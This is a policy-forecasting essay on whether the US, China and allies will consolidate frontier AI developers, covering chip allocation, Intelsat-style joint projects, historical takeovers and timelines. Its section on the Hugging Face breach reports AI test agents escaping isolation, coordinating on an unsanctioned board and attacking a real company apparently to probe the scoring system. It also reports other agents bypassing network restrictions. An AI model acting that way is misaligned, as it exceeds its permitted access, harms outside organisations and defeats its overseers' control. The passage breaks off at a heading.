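By early December 2026, the English-language press had published no credible report of a plan to merge Chinese AI developers. This is only moderate evidence that no plan exists, because Beijing can prepare such decisions in secret. It has merged large competitors before, such as the country's two main train makers in 2015. But it already owned both, whereas private founders and investors still hold large stakes in the leading AI developers.

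Huawei plans to give DeepSeek most of the supply of the Ascend 960DT, a training chip due in early 2027, in return for help with chip design, according to Freedom Bunker, a weak source that cites The Information. This is the nearest thing to a report of concentration, but it describes a deal between two companies, mentions no state order, and covers only one of the several types of chip Huawei makes.

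DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's current Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. If they match the average speed of Huawei's 2026 chips, they would equal about 94,000 H100s. That is 11 percent of Huawei's output for the year and 3 percent of China's estimated stock of compute.

Other large developers are turning to different suppliers. Tencent may move up to half of its planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and services, at least 30 billion yuan, to Chinese suppliers, including Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba is shifting money to its own chip unit, and ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). So no single company could easily take most of China's chips through an exclusive deal with Huawei.

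These designs still need factories. The new American rules make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea, and China's main chipmaker, SMIC, can expand only slowly. SMIC is partly state-owned, so Beijing could favour a developer by telling SMIC whose chips to make first, without merging any AI companies or buying their shares.

### One champion, a handful or many?

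Current policy suggests that China will have a few strong developers and many weaker ones. Cities keep funding new companies, and national funds and stock markets support several of the leaders. Beijing complains about waste but still wants new companies to challenge the established ones. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls this "managed pluralism".

A single champion would require a much more drastic policy. A developer twelve months behind the leader needs about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, if it uses compute no more efficiently than OpenAI:

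1.7 million / 2.9 million ≈ 59 percent

For a Chinese company to become a frontier AI developer, the Chinese government would have to give it well over half of all the AI compute in China. A developer twice as efficient as OpenAI would still need 29 percent of that compute. No known plan would give DeepSeek or any other company that much.

These few companies may not stay at the frontier, though, if Beijing keeps dividing scarce chips among them. Officials would have to choose between the companies to concentrate the chips, and the national team shows how easily they could choose the wrong one.

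## Joint AGI projects among allied states

Like China, America's allies have too few chips spread over too many developers, and their chips are also divided between governments. Several proposals would have these countries build AI together, with or without the United States. The effect on the number of frontier developers depends on what the members agree to build and to stop building.

| Design | What the members would do | Effect on the number |
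|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition project | Develop frontier AI together and ban it elsewhere in their countries | Down in the American bloc, possibly to one |
| Middle-power project | Pool money, chips and staff for a new developer | Up by one, if it reaches the threshold |
| Shared research laboratory, or "CERN for AI" | Share computers and research | None, unless the laboratory trains a frontier base model |

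Middle powers are countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan, which have large economies but no frontier developer.

### The Intelsat precedent

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most detailed plan for a US-led project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell the consortium's history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

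In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company under government influence, to set up a satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat. Members contributed capital and received satellite service, a share of the returns and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

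Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the network. The United States started with 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen types of important decision also needed 12.5 percent of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so the United States needed some European support. On some matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days so that Europe could not block a decision forever.

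The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management away from COMSAT. By then Intelsat covered every continent. At first its members could not set up competing regional systems, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade.

### Who would control an Intelsat for AGI

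MacAskill proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential suppliers to the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, even though the project would depend on chips from Taiwan's TSMC.

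The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15 percent. Countries that obey the project's limits on training would receive 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to new members. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could not vote.

With 52 percent, the United States could settle most matters alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company develops the AI, what values it follows and when the project releases a model. However, MacAskill's draft treaty doesn't guarantee that the allies could block such a decision. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares could vote, and the American share of the votes would be:

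52 / 77 ≈ 67.5 percent

That is just over two-thirds. MacAskill's table of proposals closes this gap by also requiring two-thirds of the nine founding members, or six, to agree. The treaty would need the same rule to give the allies a real veto.

The treaty would expire five years after the project built AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why MacAskill wants a temporary arrangement among several democracies. If AI sped up its own development enough, the first project to build AGI could become powerful enough to be in effect a world government. Involving several governments would let them stop any one of them from becoming a dictatorship, and making the arrangement temporary would let them design permanent institutions later, with AI's help.

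### What companies could still train

Member countries would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP outside the project unless the project approved the run and could check that the resulting model would be unable to do much of the work of AI research. In a related note described in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), MacAskill argues for restricting only the most dangerous abilities while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. He is unsure whether this is technically feasible. It looks difficult, because a model that writes software well is also useful for AI research.

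The project would not employ the researchers itself. It would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to train models three to ten times larger than they otherwise would. The choice of contractors would therefore decide the number of frontier developers. If three companies won contracts and each trained its own models, three would remain, though they would have to share the project's chips. Suppose instead that one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP while everyone else stayed at 10^27. If methods improved threefold a year, the others would need this long to match it:

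ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The excluded companies would fall outside even a twelve-month limit. They could still sell smaller models, but the American bloc would have one frontier developer.

China could keep its frontier developers only by staying outside the arrangement, and any country that did so would lose all AI-related trade with the members. Countries that observed the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

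MacAskill considers the plan unusually feasible because the United States would run the project from day to day and the allies would influence only a few decisions. But Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress from a line of research that it doesn't plan to continue. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only moderately, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

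### One project for the whole world

A stricter plan would leave one frontier developer in the world. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a single secure facility with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Outside the facility, member countries would prohibit training runs above about 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit, and require cloud providers to enforce the ban. The United States and China could lead the project, and every country could take part.

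MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and build stronger ones only after proving the earlier ones safe. If it found no proof, it would stop. Its researchers would sign non-compete clauses. *Taking control* (2023), a follow-up, also gives MAGIC the job of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally.

The 2023 proposal acknowledges that centralizing research could slow it down. As an alternative, it suggests a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which might preserve more than one lineage. It doesn't address whether governments would agree to any of this. MacAskill's plan needs the consent of a few allies, whereas MAGIC needs the United States and China to give up their leading developers. In September 2026, neither government supported even a slowdown.

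### What a "CERN for AI" would train

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, lets scientists from many countries use machines that few of their governments could afford alone. People use "CERN for AI" to mean anything from a joint safety institute to a public developer of frontier models. A safety institute could do valuable research without training a large base model, and it would not change the number of developers.

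The European Commission has applied the comparison to its planned gigafactories, which are meant for many users rather than one frontier developer. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The EU and its member states would contribute up to €10 billion, and they hope to attract at least €20 billion in private money.

Countries can also pool chips to run a model that already exists. Laboratories and cloud providers in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia did this for Apertus, a Swiss open-source model (Taipei Times, 2025). This made the model freely available around the world but did not create a new model lineage.

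### Plans for a middle-power developer

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) argues that middle powers can reach the frontier together but not separately. Its coauthors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The paper proposes a few core research sites, with members contributing money, chips, data or staff in return for rights to the models. Governments would oversee the project, but its leaders would make the daily decisions.

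According to the proposal, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many could join, because it includes people who moved to California years ago and because citations are a poor measure of who can train a frontier model today.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) proposes something much more expensive, a new company that the EU, Canada and Australia would fund together. Anton Leicht wrote the paper just after the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, which showed allies how suddenly they could lose access to American models. The new company would absorb useful teams from Mistral and other developers, but not their management or brands, because those developers have not reached the frontier. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, though Leicht doubts that they would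 risk their relations with Washington.

Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for chips and data centres. He allots $65 billion to staff and $80 billion to measures such as electricity subsidies to keep voters' support. He argues that a cheaper version would be pointless, because it would produce a developer that lagged behind the leaders and would be no use if the US government cut off access to the best models. He concedes that governments are unlikely to pay for the full version.

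Other proposals for middle powers wouldn't add a frontier developer. Brookings recommends joint work on industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other areas where buyers care who controls the system. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, urges Britain and Canada to cooperate on deploying AI. These plans would reduce some kinds of dependence more cheaply than Leicht's.

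### Official steps and a cross-border merger

Governments have so far cooperated mostly on supply chains and technology partnerships. Canada and Germany have issued a joint declaration of intent, and the Sovereign Technology Alliance has been launched, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good*. Japan, South Korea and the EU belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that covers minerals, chips and other parts of the AI supply chain.

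At the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to protect against AI's risks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one (BetaKit, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). Such a coalition could set safety standards without building any models.

Companies have gone further than governments. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) links the April deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha to the wider push for alternatives to American and Chinese AI. Neither company was among the nine developers within twelve months of the frontier in June, so combining them removes no frontier developer. It could add one only if the combined company obtained far more compute.

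### Could the middle powers gather enough chips?

A developer twelve months behind the leader needs about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Abecassis and colleagues count only 79,000 in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, or 5 percent of that. The true number is probably higher, because their source lists individual clusters and misses many. The source shows 231,000 for China, where Epoch AI's sales estimates imply about 2 million. If it missed the same share in the other G7 countries, they would have about 680,000, or 40 percent of what such a developer needs. Private companies own many of these chips and use them for other work.

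Planned public and joint projects would add more chips. The table assumes that the EU spends its entire €30 billion on chips at the price in South Korea's budget, about $33,000 per H100-equivalent. It converts Vera Rubin chips to H100-equivalents at the rate used for Korea.

| Project | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | 1,060,000 |
| Japan's Noetra (27,500 Rubin chips) | 242,000 |
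| South Korea's frontier programme | 88,000 |
| Germany's Jupiter supercomputer | 24,000 |
| Total | about 1.4 million |

Noetra is a Japanese consortium that develops models for robots and industry. Together, these chips would provide 83 percent of the 2026 threshold. A developer with no customers might need only half the threshold, or 850,000, which the chips would exceed. But the gigafactories don't exist yet. If the threshold grows 4.4-fold in 2027, half of it will be 3.7 million, and the same chips will provide only 38 percent of that half. The governments would also have to take nearly all the chips away from their intended users.

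Leicht's budget comes closer. He proposes buying 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, equal to about 6.8 million H100s. That would exceed half the threshold until about mid-2028 if the threshold kept growing 4.4-fold a year, or until spring 2029 if it grew 2.5-fold a year. Because he would spread the purchases over four years, many of the chips would arrive too late. The project could stay at the frontier only if it bought most of them early and then found money for more.

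The 2025 blueprint's cost estimate looks too low by comparison. It projects that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, which would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents at the Korean price. That is little more than a third of what a developer twelve months behind already needs. The blueprint warns that the figure covers one cluster, not a developer's annual budget, and expects better methods to make up for some of the missing compute, as they have for DeepSeek.

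### Speed, chips and security

Negotiations could take up much of the time available. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that Intelsat took only two years to go from an American law to a signed agreement. The United States negotiated with a small group, and the members postponed their hardest disagreements. But the network took another five years to cover the world. Governments also controlled the rockets it needed, whereas private companies own most AI chips. A middle-power project would probably move more slowly than a US-led one. Brookings notes that EU countries must agree unanimously on the bloc's long-term budget, and they already compete to host data centres.

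The location of the chips matters because a host government can seize them. MacAskill would put half of the project's chips in the United States and give every founding government a switch that could shut them all down. He admits that the United States might refuse. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. This would be easier to accept but would protect the allies less, because the United States could keep running its share.

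A project with many members would also give spies more places to steal a model. In a comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one reader argued that this problem could outweigh all the benefits. To reduce the risk, MacAskill proposes limiting full membership, securing the project heavily and splitting the encrypted weights between the founders, so that unlocking them would require the consent of six of the nine. Splitting protects stored weights well, but a data centre must normally decrypt a model to run it, so the host country might still be able to take a working copy.

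Export licences are a bigger threat to a project that excludes the United States, because Washington could refuse to let Nvidia sell it chips. Leicht suggests that the members threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials in return, which would give Nvidia a reason to lobby for the sale. Brookings opposes using supplies this way because it could provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. The threat would also take time to work, since the United States already has most of the world's AI chips and would be affected only when it needed new ones.

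American officials may object to a separate project before it orders any chips. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter saying that countries can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter seems to be aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover a middle-power developer. It is unclear whether the department ever sent it. Washington could instead offer individual members data centres and easier access to chips in return for leaving the project. Leicht proposes making members commit most of their money in advance, so that a country that left would lose it.

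### Why would the United States share?

The United States led in satellites too, but it built Intelsat with other countries. It wanted support in developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory. MacAskill and Hadshar think the United States needs its allies even more for AI, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The allies could offer secure supplies, talented researchers and money, or threaten to withhold their machines and close their markets.

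Money alone is unlikely to persuade the United States to join a joint project. Under MacAskill's shares, the other founders would contribute 15 percent of the cost, and American companies already raise huge sums without giving foreign governments a vote. The supplies that allies could offer are a better incentive, but the United States can often get them through ordinary trade and pressure. The Fable 5 order, which cut off allied citizens along with everyone else, suggests that officials gave little thought to sharing in 2026.

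MacAskill expects governments to bargain differently if they believe that AI will soon speed up its own development dramatically. Allies that feared losing all influence might then make threats that seem implausible now. But American leaders who shared that belief would also see more value in keeping the technology to themselves. He thinks they are more likely to regard AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case, the allies' offer to share the costs would matter more, though 15 percent is a small offer.

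## What would make a state consolidate its developers, and how fast it could act

A government is unlikely to merge its AI developers, or to share a project with its allies, unless an emergency makes the present arrangement look intolerable. Several smaller emergencies hit the AI industry in the second half of 2026, and the US government responded to them without seizing or merging any developers.

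### What could trigger consolidation

The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington toward a takeover: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a training run or release that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. It also lists a major military crisis and a catastrophic cyber or biological incident among the conditions for outright nationalization.

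A government can respond to any of these by regulating several separate companies. The number of developers falls only if officials go further.

| Trigger | Response that keeps developers separate | Decision that would consolidate them |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a danger threshold | Mandatory tests; limits on who can use the model | Only one approved site may train models above the threshold |
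| Officials lose sight of training runs | Reporting rules; inspectors in each company | All frontier training moves to one facility that officials can watch |
| The military depends on frontier models | Contracts that guarantee access | The military picks one supplier, and the president sends it other developers' chips |
| A rival's breakthrough | More funding; tighter export controls | Developers pool compute and methods to catch up |
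| War | Priority for military orders | One project gets the chips that remain |
| An AI catastrophe | Closing or restricting the developer responsible | A ban on frontier training that exempts one project |

Military dependence on AI developers gives a government good reason to want control over them, but little reason to want fewer of them. With three suppliers, for example, the Pentagon can replace one that rejects its terms.

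The danger threshold and the loss of visibility are also fairly weak reasons to merge the companies. Supervising three companies takes perhaps three times as many inspectors as supervising one, but adding inspectors is much easier than carrying out a merger. Officials would need a further reason to think supervision had failed, such as proof that companies were hiding training runs or could not stop spies from stealing their models.

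Pooling developers' resources could directly help a state counter a rival's breakthrough, though merging three equal developers might gain only about five months of progress. War is probably the strongest reason to consolidate. If fighting over Taiwan stopped chip deliveries, the American bloc's supply of compute would stop growing, and officials would have to decide who could use the existing chips. Dividing them evenly might leave no developer able to train a larger model.

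### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI was testing the cyber ability of about 1,200 agents, which it had meant to isolate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

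Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). For about a week after the attack, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, so officials relying on its reports could not have known either.

Other breaches soon became public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. That month an OpenAI agent bypassed network restrictions during a training run, and OpenAI paused most training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Employees of the frontier companies had already asked in July for tools to slow the whole field down, and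 Amodei called for a slowdown in September.

The government's main response came on 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review compliance. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as effectively a form of self-policing.

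### What followed from October to December

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Clayton. Its other leaders are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the period began when the force adopted its charter on 15 October, so the report is due around 12 February 2027.

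According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the charter asks for ways to use existing authorities to strengthen the federal response to incidents. So it doesn't ask for the new law that a merger would probably need.

The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, and Michael is building a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But Stan reports that no new laws or rules were discussed at the first formal meeting. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Established companies could write standards that newcomers found hard to meet, but each established company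 would still train its own models.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It coordinates investigations and prosecutions that involve AI but does not take control of developers. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the founding memo, which calls for advice on laws that support innovation "without burdensome regulation".

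Congress may want more. In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Later that month, top Democrats demanded new restrictions in response to reports of safety alarms inside the frontier companies (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

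The proposals so far would regulate developers rather than merge them. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. One group of business leaders wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Senator John Hickenlooper would regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). In January, Senator Sanders plans to bring back his bill to ban superintelligence. It would let the government break up companies that violate it, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

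The president could veto even these bills. Democrats are four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

Company leaders also kept asking for limits. Hours after Amodei published his essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

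On 2 December the government faced something close to a danger threshold. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had made discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new theoretical way to attack mathematical problems that encryption depends on, though it said nobody could yet use the method in practice.

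Officials responded by advising organisations to adopt newer encryption standards, and eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publicly backed them, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Because the companies had told the government about the discoveries, officials had less reason to think they needed direct control.

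The next day the Super Intelligence Force met the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to hire an auditor and set up an internal monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The January deadline is more than six months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

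### How strong a trigger must be

The government could have responded faster to the Hugging Face breach, since in June it had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after release. It chose a slower and milder response even though OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company, while Fable 5's flaw had only shown that such attacks were possible.

This suggests that a serious breach with limited damage is not enough to cause consolidation. It is weaker evidence of how a state would respond to a disaster, because none of the 2026 incidents is known to have killed anyone. The developers also made it easier for officials to wait by pausing some of their own work. Trump prefers light regulation, so another president might have reacted more strongly, but judging by the Democrats' proposals, a stronger reaction would probably have meant inspections and licences.

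A merger would also have done little to prevent these breaches, because a single national project could isolate its agents just as poorly. A trigger is more likely to lead to consolidation if the separation between companies is part of the problem, as it was for the American railways in 1917.

### How fast past takeovers went

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the railway companies set up a board to coordinate their trains voluntarily. By December, loaded freight cars were jammed around the eastern ports. President Wilson announced a takeover on 26 December, and the government took control two days later. It soon ordered the railways to run as one system, so trains could take the best route regardless of who owned the tracks.

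The accord of September 2026 resembles the railways' voluntary board, which Wilson gave eight months before deciding that voluntary cooperation had failed. A president could decide the same about the accord if war or a chip shortage made separate developers a serious obstacle.

| Case | Decision | Government takes control or a stake | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 26 December 1917 | 28 December 1917 | 2 days | Back with their owners in March 1920 |
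| Steel mills | 8 April 1952 | That night | Hours | Back with their owners on 2 June, after the Supreme Court ruled |
| Atomic programme | 1 August 1946, when Truman signed the law | 1 January 1947 | 5 months | A civilian commission replaced the Army |
| Intel | 11 August 2025, when Trump met the chief executive | 22 August 2025, when they agreed the deal | 11 days | A stake of about 10 percent, without control |

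Wilson could take over the railroads in two days because Congress had given him the power 16 months earlier, in August 1916. Truman seized the steel mills even faster, but no law authorized him to, and he had to give them back after 55 days.

Passing a law takes longer. Truman asked Congress for atomic energy legislation in October 1945 and signed the law ten months later. Transferring the programme took another five months, although the government already owned it and had no shareholders to pay or rival teams to combine.

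Informal pressure can work as fast as a seizure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026, during an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. The board said on 17 November that it did not plan to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that it had reinstated him by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. The government did not need a law or a share of the company to apply this pressure.

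### Merging takes longer than seizing

The government had control of the railways within two days but took until May 1918 to replace the companies' presidents with federal managers. The companies remained legally separate throughout. In 1920 Congress told a federal commission to plan their merger into a limited number of systems. The commission finished its plan in December 1929, and the railways never carried it out.

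AI laboratories can merge much faster if they already have the same owner. Google announced in April 2023 that it would combine its Google Brain team with DeepMind, and it released the first Gemini model seven and a half months later. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to settle ownership, antitrust and pay before they could start combining their teams.

China can merge companies quickly when it owns them. Its two main train makers announced their merger at the end of December 2014, and the combined company's shares began trading the following June. Merging private AI developers would probably take longer, since Jack Ma did not give up control of Ant Group until two years after regulators halted its stock listing.

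WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A merger that halted new training for as long as Google took to produce Gemini could erase much or all of that lead. Officials who feared a Chinese breakthrough would therefore have reasons both for and against a merger.

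### Is there enough time?

If AI research is automated as early as some expect, a state would have little time to merge developers. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), but more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks its agents completed in 2026 still needed human help, according to Help Net Security. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, estimated in May that there was about a 60 percent chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported.

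Measurements of AI agents point to a similar date. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a 50 percent success rate. To reach a working year of about 2,000 hours, the length would have to double about seven times:

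log2(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7

That takes 28 to 31 months from March 2026, ending between July and October 2028. But METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and research is harder to measure than the software tasks it tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. But the panel's definition requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so automated AI research could come years earlier. The institute also thinks its median expert is underestimating recent progress.

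The table compares these dates with how long different state actions might take if they started in December 2026. The times are rough estimates based on the cases above and on how long ordinary mergers and construction projects take.

| State action | Legal step | Likely time to take effect | Before March 2028? | Before 2047? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a model | An export-control letter | Days | Yes | Yes |
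| Take a small stake | An agreement with the company, and usually money from Congress | Weeks to a year | Yes | Yes |
| Send scarce chips to one developer | A presidential finding under the Defense Production Act | Weeks for an order, months for delivery | Probably | Yes |
| Seize a developer | An emergency order, then a law to defend it in court | Days | Yes, but courts could soon reverse it | Yes, with a law |
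| License frontier training | A new law and detailed rules | 1 to 2 years | Possibly | Yes |
| Merge two willing developers | Antitrust approval or an exemption, and shareholder votes | 1 to 2 years, including a first joint model | Possibly | Yes |
| Force the leaders into one project | A new law, compensation and court cases | 2 to 4 years | Unlikely | Yes |
| Build a project with allies | A treaty, and laws in several countries | 3 years or more | No | Yes |

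Suppose that in January 2027 Congress took up a bill to merge the leading developers, and moved as fast as it did on atomic energy. The bill would become law in November 2027, and the government would take control in April 2028. If the merger went as smoothly as Google's, the first joint model would appear around the end of 2028. Even without lawsuits, the project would miss OpenAI's target by about nine months.

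If the later forecasts are right, the government would have time for every action in the table, but consolidation would have to last much longer. The government gave back the railways after 26 months, once the war was over. A national project founded in 2028 would have to last through at least four presidential elections before 2047, and any new administration or Congress could split it up.

Congress could make a merger feasible before the early date by giving the president a standby power to pool compute in a war or similar emergency, like the power over the railways it granted in 1916. The president could then issue an order within days for the leading developers to combine their training runs, though their engineers would need months to carry it out.

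## Whether each bloc would end with one frontier developer

Mergers, favouritism and chip shortages could together leave the world with two frontier developers. The forecast is that only two developers, one in the American bloc and one in China, will be within the stated lag of the best model when AI first becomes transformative.

In June 2026, no lag limit would have given each bloc exactly one frontier developer. The closest Chinese developer on Epoch AI's index, Alibaba, was 6.9 months behind, and any limit loose enough to include it also included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For each bloc to end with one, three of those four would have to merge, stop or fall behind, and exactly one Chinese company would have to keep up.

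### Merger, champion or protected leader

A bloc can get down to one developer in three ways:

- **State merger:** the government combines the developers, or forbids all but one to train frontier models.
- **State champion:** the competitors stay in business, but the government's favourite gets so many of the chips and contracts that they can't keep up.
- **Protected leader:** a private company pulls away on its own, probably by automating its research, and the government then helps it stay ahead.

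The forecaster Eli Lifland argues in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, that a company the government favours "can probably just crush their competitors", even if the competitors' models are nearly as good. The American evidence so far doesn't support this, since Anthropic's revenue tripled after the Pentagon blacklisted it and signed with OpenAI, although the government never cut off Anthropic's compute.

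A protected leader needs a lead worth protecting. Since GPT-4, no developer has led for much more than three months.

### How AI 2027 gets there

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario in which each bloc ends with one frontier developer. It describes events month by month and is based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises. Its two leading companies are fictional, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

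China moves toward a single frontier developer by merger. In mid-2026 it has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leadership starts to nationalize AI research by making companies share information. Over the next year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to a secure zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August 2027 DeepCent has nearly all of the country's compute.

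OpenBrain is a protected leader. It starts 3 to 9 months ahead of its American competitors and uses AI to speed up its own research. In February 2027 officials discuss nationalizing the company, but the president's advisers warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to its defence contract. After China steals one of OpenBrain's models, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. In July the competitors ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has the president's support.

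In August the White House prepares a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take competitors' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. In October government officials join the company's leaders on an oversight committee. The story then splits into two endings, and in the more hopeful one the government does combine the leading American projects.

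Whether this leaves one developer per bloc depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count as frontier. In July 2027 the other American companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so they are about six months behind and would still count under a nine-month limit. A four-month limit would exclude them but include DeepCent, which is only two months behind in August, leaving one developer in each country. The shorter limit makes more sense at this point in the story, because OpenBrain is making a year's worth of progress in training methods every month.

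### What has matched the scenario so far

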